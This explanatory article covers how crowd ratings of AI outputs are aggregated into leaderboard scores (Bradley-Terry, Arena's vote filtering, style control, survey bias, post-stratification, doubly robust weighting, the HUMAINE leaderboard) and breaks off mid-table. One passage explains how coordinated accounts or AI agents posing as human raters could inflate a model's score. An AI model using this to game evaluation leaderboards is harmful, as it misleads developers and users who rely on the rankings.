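# Aggregating Crowd Ratings of AI Outputs and Calibrating Them with Verified Samples

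## How do crowd ratings become a score for an AI model?

In crowd rating, many people judge an AI system's outputs, and an organisation combines their judgments into a score. AI companies use these scores to choose between versions of a model and to train the next one. Public leaderboards use them to rank models from competing companies. A *rating pool* is all the ratings given to a set of outputs, regardless of who gave them. A large pool is usually an *unverified pool*, meaning that nobody has checked whether each rater is one real person or whether the raters read what they rated.

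Ratings come in a few forms. A rater can give a single answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the model's score is usually the share of thumbs up. A rater can also grade an answer with stars, and the score is usually the mean. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, generally without knowing which model wrote which.

Pools also differ in where they come from. Product feedback comes from people using a chatbot or coding tool for their own purposes, and only those who choose to leave a rating are counted. A company can instead recruit and pay a panel, so it knows who the raters are but can afford far fewer ratings. An open website takes ratings from any visitor.

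Arena is the best-known open website of this kind. It began as a research project at UC Berkeley and the research group LMSYS, ran as Chatbot Arena, and was called LMArena when it became a company. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard alone showed 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026). Scale AI, a data-labelling company, publishes a similar leaderboard with roughly 7,400 to 23,800 votes per model.

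Arena uses pairwise comparisons because it is hard to hold many different people to one grading standard (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). If a generous rater adds one star to every answer and a severe rater subtracts one, their ratings of the same answer differ by two stars. But neither habit changes which of two answers the rater prefers, because it shifts both ratings equally. However, a pairwise choice doesn't show whether either answer was good.

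### The Bradley-Terry model

A pool of pairwise votes is a long list of wins and losses. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for comparison experiments, turns the list into one number per AI model. It gives each model $m$ a strength $R_m$, and the chance that a voter prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

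Turned round, the formula gives the gap between two models from the share $p$ of votes that A wins:

$$R_A - R_B = 400 \log_{10} \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If A wins 640 of 1,000 votes against B, then $p/(1-p) = 0.64/0.36 = 1.78$. The base-10 logarithm of 1.78 is 0.25, and multiplying by 400 gives a gap of 100 points. The 400, like the 1,000 that Arena adds to every score, only makes the numbers look like chess ratings. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call the change of scale "purely cosmetic" in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*. Only the gaps between scores have meaning, since adding 50 points to every model's score would not change any prediction.

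Voters can also call a tie, which Arena scores as half a win for each side. So 500 wins, 280 ties and 220 losses give the same 100-point lead as 640 wins and 360 losses. Arena's interface has also offered a "both are bad" button. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran a smaller arena, fitted its ratings the way Arena does, and scored "both are bad" as half a win for each side. Two excellent answers then affect the ratings the same way as two useless ones.

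The more votes there are, the smaller the gap that can be distinguished from a tie. If one model wins 64% of 1,000 independent votes, the 95% interval around its 100-point lead runs from about 78 to 122. For some other gaps, the table gives the corresponding share of votes and the number of direct votes at which a 95% interval would just exclude a tie. These figures come from the formula above and assume that the two models are compared only with each other.

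| Gap in points | Share of votes for the stronger model | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51% | about 9,500 |
| 20 | 53% | about 1,200 |
| 34 | 55% | about 400 |
| 100 | 64% | about 50 |

On 22 November 2026, the first-place model on Arena's text leaderboard led the second by seven points and the fifteenth by 34. With a 34-point gap, voters comparing the two models would be expected to prefer the lower-ranked model's answer 45% of the time.

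With many models, Arena cannot measure the gap between every two models directly. Its 427 models form 90,951 pairs, with an average of about 100 votes per pair, and some pairs have no votes because Arena retired one model before adding the other. The Bradley-Terry model instead estimates all the strengths together. It finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable by minimizing the sum of $-\log p$ over all votes, where $p$ is the probability that the strengths give to a vote's outcome. This is a logistic regression with one coefficient per model. Arena fits the whole pool at once, whereas its early Elo scores, like those in chess, changed after every vote and depended on the order of the votes.

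Such a fit relies heavily on indirect evidence. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and should win 76% of their votes, even if nobody has ever compared them. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this strong assumption on 1.8 million public Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* and found that it fails in a consistent way for closely related models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, but their results against common opponents implied 60.3%. On Arena's scale, that is a lead of 105 points instead of 73.

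Across all pairs of versions of the same model, votes were more one-sided than the Bradley-Terry model predicted from their scores, as if the gap between the scores were 37% larger (95% interval 20% to 76%). The figure drops to 19% if ties count as half wins, which is Arena's rule. The order of the leaderboard hardly changed when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for the effect, so the single score seems adequate for ranking a mix of different models. But a count of the votes between two versions is a better guide for a company that wants to know how often users will prefer its new version to its old one.

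### Style control

Voters like long answers with headings and bullet points. That may be a fair verdict on the answer, or it may be a reaction to its looks. Arena's response is to put the looks into the regression as covariates, that is, as extra measured quantities that can explain a vote. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) the log-odds of a win for A (the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$) become

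$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\ln 10}{400}(R_A - R_B) + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4$$

where the four $z$ are the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold passages and lists. Each difference enters as a proportion, $(f_A - f_B)/(f_A + f_B)$, which is then standardised. The proportion matters because 20 extra tokens (word fragments, the units in which language models write) make a large difference between answers of 20 and 40 tokens and almost none between answers of 500 and 520.

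The regression estimates the $\gamma$ coefficients and the strengths from the same votes. The coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. An answer whose length advantage is one standard deviation above zero gains about 43 points, and each markdown feature adds between 3 and 5. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

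Correcting for style can go too far. LMSYS pointed out that its data are observational and that some causes, such as step-by-step reasoning, make an answer both longer and better. A regression cannot separate the effects of length and quality in these cases, so the length coefficient may include part of the effect of quality. A style-controlled score is best read as an estimate of how often voters would prefer the model if both answers had the same length and formatting.

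The coefficients also don't carry over from one pool to another. Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train an assistant from the same base model, let visitors vote on the results, and estimated new style coefficients from 795 votes. Lists and bold text had far larger coefficients than in Arena's 2024 figures, and the interval for length included zero. Style control cut the lead of NVIDIA's own version of the model over the best agent-trained one from 21 points (1,182 to 1,161) to 1 point (1,095 to 1,094). According to the same paper, style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. Arena went back to the plain rating model, without style control, for its new search leaderboard that August, after noticing that style had different effects there.

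Covariates can also adjust for other voter habits. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons partway through. In these votes, it found that voters favored the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the chat. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists a new covariate for each of these effects.

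### Which votes count at Arena

Arena's central rule, given in its *FAQ*, is that a vote counts only if the voter casts it before the names of the two models appear. Votes in the side-by-side mode, where users pick the models, don't count toward the ranking. Anyone can vote as often as they like. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, about 70% of votes were the first in their session, and the longest session had 118 votes.

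Arena then removes some of the votes it has collected. Since July 2025 it has limited the number of votes it keeps for the most frequently repeated prompts, which removed around 10% of all votes at the time. It also uses a language model to find conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity ("What is your name?"). These accounted for fewer than 4% of votes. In September 2025 Arena added a filter against users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. The comparisons that start inside one-model chats have counted since May 2026.

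A model needs a stable rating to appear on the leaderboard. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* gives a minimum of 1,000 votes, though the number is typically higher. According to the table above, 1,000 votes between two models are enough to separate them if their ratings are a little over 20 points apart, but not enough to rank the models at the top of the current leaderboard.

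Companies may also test several unreleased variants under code names. If a company tests five equally good variants with 1,000 votes each and releases the one with the highest score, luck will make that score about 13 points too high on average (a rough calculation, based on a standard error of 11 points). Votes cast after the choice don't have this bias. Arena marks such a model's score as preliminary until it has received enough votes after its public release.

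### Bias, variance and the effective number of votes

A score is an estimate of something, and its quality depends on what that something is. The *target population* is the people, or the outputs, about which the score is meant to speak: all users of a product, say, or all adults in a country. Let $\theta$ be the share of that population that would prefer A to B, and $\hat\theta$ the share in the pool. The *variance* of $\hat\theta$ measures how much it would jump about if one collected the same number of votes again in the same way. Its *bias* is the error that remains on average over such repetitions, $E[\hat\theta] - \theta$, and more votes of the same kind do not shrink it. The *mean squared error* puts the two together:

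$$E[(\hat\theta - \theta)^2] = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose that 60% of the target population prefers A, but 64% of the people who vote on the website do. The bias is 4 percentage points, or 30 points on Arena's scale. With 1,000 votes, the standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points and the typical error (the root of the mean squared error) is 4.3. With 100,000 votes, the typical error is still 4.0, so the published interval would be very narrow but centered on the wrong value.

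Weighting is the usual correction for a bias whose cause is known, and Arena uses it because it shows some pairs of models more often than others. Its policy allows for adjustments to the sampling, such as showing new and leading models more often (Arena, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly true, every selection of pairs would eventually lead to the same strengths. Since it is only roughly true, pairs that appear more often would pull the scores towards their own results. Chiang and colleagues therefore gave each vote the weight $1/P(a)$, where $P(a)$ is the probability of showing the pair $a$. If Arena shows one pair nine times as often as another, each vote on that pair gets a ninth of the weight, so the two pairs count equally in total.

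Weighting costs precision. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted random ratings that would give the same accuracy as the ratings at hand, and for independent votes with weights $w_i$ it is approximately

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

If 9,000 votes on a common pair have weight 1 and 1,000 votes on a rare pair have weight 9, the weights add up to 18,000 and their squares to 90,000. The effective sample size is $18{,}000^2/90{,}000 = 3{,}600$, so the 10,000 votes give an estimate only about as precise as 3,600 equally weighted votes would. When Arena strengthened its reweighting in July 2025, the same effect made the intervals wider, and more models tied.

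The formula covers only the loss from unequal weights, but votes also provide less information when they resemble one another. Bakshi and colleagues found that the votes in their 2024 data varied 1.71 times as much as independent votes would under their model, and 1.13 times as much in a 2025 release. Repeat voters or a poorly fitting model may explain the difference. Taken at face value, the 2024 figure means that 1,000 votes provide about as much information as 585 independent votes.

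Arena claims that its scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling probabilities, because of the reweighting. This is a fair claim about the choice of pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. But the weights don't account for who voted or how carefully.

### Four sources of error

Rater errors have four main sources, which distort a score in different ways. In the examples below, A would win 64% of the votes if raters made no errors, which corresponds to a 100-point lead.

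*Careless raters* click without reading, or read too fast to notice mistakes. If a fifth of the votes are coin flips, A's share falls to $0.8 \times 0.64 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 61.2\%$ and the gap shrinks to 79 points. Such votes shrink the gaps between all the models but don't change their order, as long as every pair gets the same share of them.

Arena shows signs of such squeezing. Chiang and colleagues asked Berkeley graduate students, acting as experts, to judge a random sample of battles again and check the facts, which took 3 to 5 minutes per battle. Arena's users had preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13B in 81% of cases, while the two experts preferred it in 89% and 87%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the extra disagreement between users and experts to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Huang and colleagues discarded votes from people who had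 not had time to read both answers, along with other noisy votes, and kept 1,291 of 1,685. Voters in the same arena passed 100 of 102 attention checks, but one answer in each check was off-topic, so the checks could catch only very careless voters.

*Unrepresentative raters* may read every word and vote honestly, but they differ from the target population. Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers interested in language models, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Suppose that hobbyists cast 80% of the votes but make up 20% of the target population, and that 70% of them prefer model A, compared with 40% of everyone else. Then 64% of the votes favor A, although only 46% of the target population prefers it. The error reverses the order of the two models, and no attention check would reveal it because every vote is sincere.

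An *automated rater* is a script or an AI agent that submits ratings as if it were a person. Its effect on the score depends on how it votes. A script that clicks at random has the same effect as a careless person, but on a larger scale. An AI agent that reads both answers and consistently favours one style biases the score towards that style, and its individual votes can look more diligent than most people's.

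*Coordinated raters* are accounts whose votes follow a common plan, whether people or programs run them. A lone bot is not necessarily one. Because coordinated votes all favor the same side, a small number can have a large effect. Adding 50 planted votes for A to 1,000 honest ones raises its share to 65.7% and widens the gap by 13 points, to 113. That increase is nearly twice the distance between first and second place on Arena in November 2026. On Arena, coordinated raters would first have to work out which of two anonymous answers came from their model, which is one reason the filter against identity questions matters to the score.

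## Does a larger pool give a more accurate score?

A larger pool makes a score more accurate only while chance is the main source of error. Beyond that point, which can come at a surprisingly small pool size, new ratings mostly narrow the uncertainty interval around a wrong score. Xiao-Li Meng's *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018) derives an exact formula for the error.

### Meng's identity

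Suppose that the target population has $N$ people, and that $G_j$ is person $j$'s opinion of a product: 1 if they like it, 0 if they don't. $R_j$ is 1 if that person's rating is in the pool and 0 if it isn't. The pool holds $n$ ratings, one per person, so the share of the population that answers is $f = n/N$. The error of the pool is its mean $\bar G_n$ minus the population's mean $\bar G_N$, and it equals

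$$\text{error} = \rho_{R,G} \, \sqrt{(1-f)/f} \;\, \sigma_G$$

The correlation $\rho_{R,G}$, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, measures how strongly rating the product is associated with liking it across the whole population. It is positive if people who like the product are more likely to rate it, and zero if raters and non-raters like it equally often.

The square root depends only on the share of the population that answers. It is 0 if everybody answers, 1 if half do, about 10 if 1% do, and about 32 if 0.1% do.

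The spread of opinion, $\sigma_G$, is the standard deviation of $G$ in the population. For a yes/no rating, it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when opinion splits evenly. If everyone agreed, it would be 0 and a single rating would be enough.

The proof starts from the pool's mean, which equals the population average of $R \times G$ divided by $f$, the average of $R$. Subtracting $\bar G_N$ leaves the covariance of $R$ and $G$ divided by $f$. Since $R$ takes only the values 0 and 1, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so the covariance is $\rho_{R,G}\sqrt{f(1-f)}\,\sigma_G$, and dividing by $f$ gives the identity. The identity holds whatever people's reasons for taking part, but it assumes that each recorded rating is the rater's real opinion, so it doesn't account for careless clicks.

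Suppose a product has 10 million users, half of whom like it, and 100,000 users rate it. Then $f = 0.01$ and the square root is 9.95. With a correlation of 0.01, the error is $0.01 \times 9.95 \times 0.5 = 0.0497$, so approval in the pool is about 55% instead of 50%. The usual 95% interval extends only 0.3 points to either side of 55%.

The same pool can be expressed as an effective sample size that now includes bias. Setting its squared error equal to that of a simple random sample gives

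$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho_{R,G}^2} = \frac{0.0101}{0.0001} = 101$$

So the 100,000 volunteers give an estimate as accurate as one from about 101 randomly chosen raters. For two equally good models, a 5-percentage-point error in the vote share corresponds to about 35 points on Arena's scale, roughly the gap between first and fifteenth place on its text leaderboard.

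In this example, a correlation of 0.01 means that 1.1% of the users who like the product rate it, compared with 0.9% of the others. Small as it is, this correlation is far larger than random selection would typically produce. Meng showed that the typical size in a simple random sample is $1/\sqrt{N-1}$, or about 0.0003 for 10 million users. He also showed that if the correlation is 0.05 and half of the population answers, the effective sample size cannot exceed 400. For the US electorate of 2016, this means that answers from 115 million people would give an estimate no more accurate than a simple random sample of 400.

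### What happens as the pool grows

Suppose that half of all users like the product, and that they are about 22% more likely to rate it than those who don't, no matter how many ratings come in. The pool then shows 55% approval on average instead of 50%. The table's figures come from a rough calculation that ignores the small correction for sampling from a finite population. The last column gives the size of a random sample with the same typical error as the pool.

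| Ratings | 95% interval, points either side | Typical error, points | Chance that the interval contains the truth | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 7.1 | 83% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 11% | 91 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 5.0 | practically 0 | 99 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 5.0 | practically 0 | 100 |

The first thousand ratings are useful, but the next 99,000 reduce the typical error by only about a quarter of a point. In general, the size of the equivalent random sample cannot exceed $\sigma_G^2/\text{bias}^2$. For an evenly split question, this limit is 2,500 with a bias of 1 point, 625 with 2 points, 100 with 5 points and 25 with 10 points.

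The correlation in Meng's identity can change as the pool grows, and it is easy to misuse the formula by treating it as constant. If the pool in the example grew to a million ratings and the correlation stayed at 0.01, the error would fall to 1.5 points. But the two groups would have to become more alike in their readiness to rate (10.3% against 9.7%). If the ratio between the groups' readiness to rate stayed the same instead, the correlation would rise to 0.033 and the error would remain at 5 points.

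Nobody can estimate the correlation from the pool alone, because everyone in the pool took part. Meng points out that if this were possible, one could also compute the pool's actual error without knowing anything about the people who stayed away. An analyst can still calculate how large a difference in participation would overturn a result. If people who prefer A are $r$ times as likely to vote as people who prefer B, the odds of a vote for A in the pool are $r$ times the odds in the population. On Arena's scale, this adds $400 \log_{10} r$ points to A's lead, however many people vote. A seven-point lead, like the one between Arena's top two text models, disappears if people who prefer the leader are 4% more likely to vote than those who prefer the runner-up. A 34-point lead disappears at 22%, and a 100-point lead at 78%.

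### A survey with 250,000 answers a week

The error of a large volunteer pool can rarely be measured, because the true value is usually unknown. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three online surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received a first dose.

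The largest survey, run by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group with Facebook, drew about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey drew about 75,000 in each two-week wave. The third, by Axios and the polling company Ipsos, drew only about 1,000 per wave. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and lent tablets to people without internet at home.

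In May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated vaccine uptake by 17 percentage points and the Census Bureau's by 14. The Axios–Ipsos survey was about 4 points too high, and its 95% intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. If the CDC's count was off by 5%, the Facebook error would still be between 14 and 20 points. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April a week of the Facebook survey was as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. A random sample of 9 people has a standard error of about 17 points on an evenly split question, which is about the size of the Facebook survey's error in May. Because only about one US adult in a thousand responded in a given week, a correlation of roughly 0.01 between responding and being vaccinated is enough to produce an error that large.

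Small surveys can be inaccurate too. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other online surveys of small to medium size, and two missed the CDC's figure.

A larger sample doesn't increase the bias itself, although the same paper's abstract describes it as one that "magnifies the effect of survey bias". A Facebook survey with 2,500 responses instead of 250,000 would have had the same bias. In the table above, the typical error even falls a little as the pool grows, but bias accounts for more of the squared error: about half with 100 ratings, and nearly all of it with 100,000. The interval shrinks around the wrong value and is then less likely to contain the right one. Meng's Law of Large Populations can be read the same way. Under this law, the error grows with $\sqrt{N}$ *relative to* the standard error of a random sample of the same size. If the share who answer and the bias both stay fixed,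 a larger population only reduces that standard error. Extra ratings therefore don't make a score less accurate, but they cost money and encourage people to trust it more than they should.

### Rankings can survive a bias that levels cannot

In *Big data, big problems* (2021), Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani, who helped run the Facebook survey, replied to an early version of the vaccine paper. They accepted that the survey overestimated uptake, but its purpose was to detect changes and compare places. The early version had equated the survey with a random sample of 20 people, a figure they thought applied only to estimating a national average.

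The researchers simulated random samples of different sizes, used each to rank the 50 states by vaccination rate, and checked how well each ranking agreed with the CDC's. On 27 March 2021, one of the survey's worst dates, a random sample needed nearly 4,000 respondents to agree with the CDC's ranking as well as the survey did. By summer it needed 15,000 to 20,000. An error that all states share cancels when the states are compared, so answers that were almost worthless for estimating vaccination rates were still quite valuable for ranking states.

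This matters for leaderboards because their main purpose is to rank models. If voters are harsher than the target population towards every model by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, and pairwise votes already remove much of that kind of error. The ranking can be wrong when voters' tastes favour some models over others, as with the hobbyists in the earlier example, who reversed the order of two models. For the ranking to be reliable, the gaps between models also have to be large compared with the differences in bias. In the final version of the vaccine paper, the Kendall rank correlation between the Facebook survey's ranking of states and the CDC's (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.31 in March, when the states had similar rates, and 0.78 in May, when their rates differed more. The top of a leaderboard is more like the March case, because only a few points separate each model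 from the next.

A large survey can also get trends wrong. The Facebook survey's error rose from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated the speed of vaccination as well as the level. Bradley and colleagues note that the error can grow even if nobody's willingness to answer surveys changes. In January, eligibility largely determined who was vaccinated. Later, personal choice did, and that choice may be more strongly correlated with answering surveys.

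Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that the correlation loses its meaning when the answers are wrong. If some respondents misreport whether they were vaccinated, the calculation counts their error as an effect of selection. In a rating pool, careless votes can narrow every gap between scores, so an operator who knew only the overall error could not tell whether to recruit different people or get the same people to read more carefully.

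### Post-stratification

An analyst who receives a finished pool cannot change how many people answered or how much the population disagrees. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of methods for volunteer data, describes data quality as the only one of the three factors that an analyst can control. Analysts do this by weighting raters unequally, to bring the weighted correlation between taking part and opinion closer to zero.

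*Post-stratification* does this with groups. The analyst computes the mean rating $\bar y_g$ in each group $g$ of raters, and then averages the groups according to their shares $W_g$ of the target population:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PS}} = \sum_g W_g \, \bar y_g$$

In the earlier example, where hobbyists cast 80% of the votes but made up 20% of the target population, the raw share for A was 64%. Post-stratification combines the hobbyists' 70% and everyone else's 40% into the correct share, $0.2 \times 0.70 + 0.8 \times 0.40 = 46\%$. Each hobbyist's vote gets a weight of $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ and every other vote a weight of $0.8/0.2 = 4$. With 1,000 votes, these weights reduce the effective sample size to 308. The weighting is worthwhile here because it removes an 18-point bias while raising the standard error to about 3 points. If the groups hardly differed in opinion, the same weights would reduce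 precision just as much but remove almost no bias.

The method requires the population share of every group. A census provides these shares for age or region, but no census counts AI hobbyists. Combining many traits also produces groups with few or no raters.

### Weighting to a reference panel

A *reference panel* can fill both gaps. It is a small sample of people, recruited with known chances of selection, that shows what the target population looks like. Its members answer the same background questions as the raters in the pool, such as how often they use AI tools, but don't need to rate anything.

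Suppose again that the target population is 10 million users, and that the panel has 1,000 members, each representing 10,000 users. If 200 of them are hobbyists, the population has about 2 million hobbyists. A pool of 100,000 raters with 80,000 hobbyists then contains 4% of all hobbyists but only 0.25% of all other users. Weighting each rater by the inverse of their group's chance of being in the pool (25 for hobbyists, 400 for the rest) again gives 46%.

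With one trait this is just post-stratification with estimated shares. Its advantage shows with many traits, or with continuous ones such as age, because a regression can then estimate each person's chance of taking part. Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, set out how to fit it. Let $\pi_i$ be the chance that a person with traits $x_i$ takes part, usually a logistic function of those traits. If the traits of the whole population were known, one could fit an ordinary logistic regression of taking part on the traits. They aren't, so the panel stands in for the population. The method chooses the coefficients that maximise

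$$\sum_{i \in \text{pool}} \ln\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i} + \sum_{i \in \text{panel}} d_i \ln(1-\pi_i)$$

where $d_i$ is the number of people for whom panel member $i$ stands.

Chen and colleagues show that we get the wrong quantity if we merge the pool and the panel and estimate the chance that a person in the merged file came from the pool. In the example, that chance would be $80{,}000/80{,}200 = 99.8\%$ for hobbyists and $20{,}000/20{,}800 = 96.2\%$ for everyone else. The inverse weights would be 1.00 and 1.04, so hobbyists would still make up 79% of the weighted pool.

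### The doubly robust version

The weights can go wrong if the regression omits a trait or has the wrong form. A second approach avoids them altogether: fit a model $m(x)$ that predicts a person's rating from their traits, using the pool, and average its predictions over the panel. This fails if the prediction model is wrong. Chen, Li and Wu combine the two approaches:

$$\hat\mu_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{\hat N_{\text{panel}}} \sum_{i \in \text{panel}} d_i \, m(x_i) + \frac{1}{\hat N_{\text{pool}}} \sum_{i \in \text{pool}} \frac{y_i - m(x_i)}{\pi_i}$$

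Here $y_i$ is the actual rating, and each $\hat N$ is the sum of the weights in its sample. The formula averages the predictions over the panel, then corrects that average using the weighted average of the prediction errors in the pool.

Suppose the prediction model is bad and gives everyone a 64% chance of preferring A, so the panel average is 64%. In the pool, hobbyists prefer A 6 points more often than predicted, and everyone else 24 points less often. With correct participation weights, the average error is $0.2 \times 6 - 0.8 \times 24 = -18$ points, and the corrected estimate is $64 - 18 = 46\%$. If the prediction model is correct and the weights are wrong, the prediction errors average zero in both groups, so the panel average of 46% needs no correction. Statisticians call the estimate *doubly robust* because it is correct if either the prediction model or the weights are correct.

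Chen and colleagues tested this in 10,000 simulated samples, with 500 volunteers and a reference sample of 1,000 from a population of 20,000. They left one of four traits out of one model at a time. Weighting alone failed when the participation model lacked the trait, and prediction alone failed when the rating model lacked it. The doubly robust estimate performed well each time. They did not simulate leaving the trait out of both models, which is hard to avoid in practice because a trait that nobody measured is missing from both. If no one asked the raters or the panel whether they were hobbyists, the doubly robust estimate in the example would be 64%, the same as the raw share.

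### The assumption about who takes part

All these corrections depend on the assumption that, among people with the same measured traits, those who rate and those who don't hold the same opinions on average. This is a strong assumption for a rating pool. Two people of the same age, education and profession may differ in how much they enjoy testing chatbots, or one may have just received an infuriating answer, and extreme opinions are a reason to leave a rating.

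Chen and colleagues also need everybody to have some chance of taking part, which is false for people who never visit the website, and people to decide independently of one another, which is false for coordinated raters. A reference panel can have problems too. Even in the Axios–Ipsos survey, only about half of the people contacted answered, according to Bradley and colleagues, so knowing a person's chance of being selected is not quite the same as knowing their chance of answering.

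The vaccine surveys show how the assumption fails. Facebook's weights ignored education, and people with no schooling beyond high school made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of US adults. This explains only part of the error, because the Census Bureau did weight by education and race, and its survey still overestimated uptake by more than 10 points in late May. Careful recruitment made more difference than careful weighting. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the carefully recruited Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender, as a rough imitation of Facebook's scheme. It overestimated uptake by just 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at the same time.

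Agreement between methods does not prove that their estimates are accurate, because they may all lack the same trait. Chen and colleagues pooled nine opt-in samples from the Pew Research Center, 9,301 people in total, and used two large government surveys as references. With a basic set of traits such as age, race and education, weighting, prediction and the doubly robust method all gave nearly the same answers with either survey. They then added further traits, including whether people did volunteer work, which only one of the surveys recorded. With that survey as the reference, the estimated shares of people active in school groups and service organisations fell markedly. Chen and colleagues consider the new estimates more reliable, but had no known true values to check them against.

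*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examined a survey of 60,000 US adults from the 2024 presidential election. The survey had drawn a representative set of adults from census data and picked, for each, the most similar person among the polling company YouGov's volunteers, so the sample resembled the population on traits such as gender and race. Chooi left out the survey's final weights because they use the election result. Donald Trump's vote share in the sample still differed from the actual result by 13 percentage points (root mean squared error across states), and by 12 among people whose vote the survey could confirm.

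The effective sample size was between 12 and 22 in every state. The 4,222 respondents in Texas were equivalent to a random sample of 19 people, and the 88 in Wyoming were equivalent to a random sample of 17.

Chooi then corrected the 2024 figures with the average correlation from the 2016 election, and the error fell from 13 points to 5. This worked because the same kind of people had stayed away both times, and Chooi warns that it may not work again. The operator of a rating pool would also need an earlier case where the true result became known, and AI ratings have no event like an election to reveal it. The alternative is to have trusted raters judge some of the same outputs and treat their judgments as the truth, which corrects the ratings themselves rather than the mix of raters.

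### HUMAINE

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a leaderboard that applies these ideas to AI models. The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK to compare 28 models. They targeted 22 demographic groups, defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation within each country, and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons per group.

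Each participant picked a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns. They then chose a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four specific qualities. An AI model checked for low effort and issued warnings, and less than 1.6% of participants had to leave after receiving three.

Their statistical model extends Bradley-Terry. Model $i$ has a general strength $\theta_i$, plus an adjustment $u_i$ that depends on who is rating: the sum of one term for the rater's age group, one for ethnicity and one for politics. In a comparison of models $i$ and $j$, the advantage of $i$ is

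$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt 3}(u_i - u_j)$$

and the probabilities of a win for $i$, a tie and a win for $j$ are proportional to $e^{\eta}$, $\nu$ and $e^{-\eta}$, where $\nu$ sets how common ties are. The adjustments are *hierarchical*, meaning that the data also determine how far groups typically differ from one another. If a group has few votes, or if groups differ little on the whole, the model pulls its adjustments towards zero, so a handful of odd votes can't move it far. Finally, Petrova and colleagues replace the raters' adjustments by averages weighted with census shares. This is post-stratification applied to strengths instead of to vote shares.

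Adding separate terms for age, ethnicity and politics requires much less data than crossing them within each country, which would produce 96 groups. But it assumes that the effects add. If young Democrats had tastes that neither young people nor Democrats share in general, the model would miss those tastes.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. The ranking of the other models varied most with age. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. A pool of mostly young voters would have ranked it well above its place in the general population,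 no matter how many of them voted.

Part of the 2.8-place shift is probably noise. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, and a single group provided an average of only 130 to 190 comparisons per model. But the ethnic and political groups were about as large and showed much smaller shifts, which suggests the age effect is real.

In a summary on the website of Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for online studies, Petrova and colleagues claim that the leaderboard "reflects the population rather than the sample". This is true for the traits they weighted, within the two countries. But the participants all chose to sign up with Prolific to take studies for money, and a 60-year-old who does that may be more at ease with chatbots than most people of that age. The weights also leave out gender, education and income, and the paper lists these omissions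 among its limitations. There is no equivalent of the CDC's count or an election result to show how much bias remains.

All three authors work for Prolific, which supplied the participants. The company has a commercial interest in the conclusion that anonymous volunteers are a poor basis for rankings and recruited participants a better one. Petrova and colleagues have published the full dataset, so others can at least test how much the ranking depends on the chosen weights.

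## Should verified raters count for more?

A *verified rater* is someone an operator has checked in some specific way, and how far to trust that rater depends on the check. A passport check shows that an account belongs to a certain person, but that person may still vote without reading the answers.

### What verification can establish

| What the operator checks | Error that it reduces | Errors that it leaves |
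|---|---|---|
| The rater is a real person | Votes from scripts and AI agents | Carelessness, unusual tastes, votes that someone pays for |
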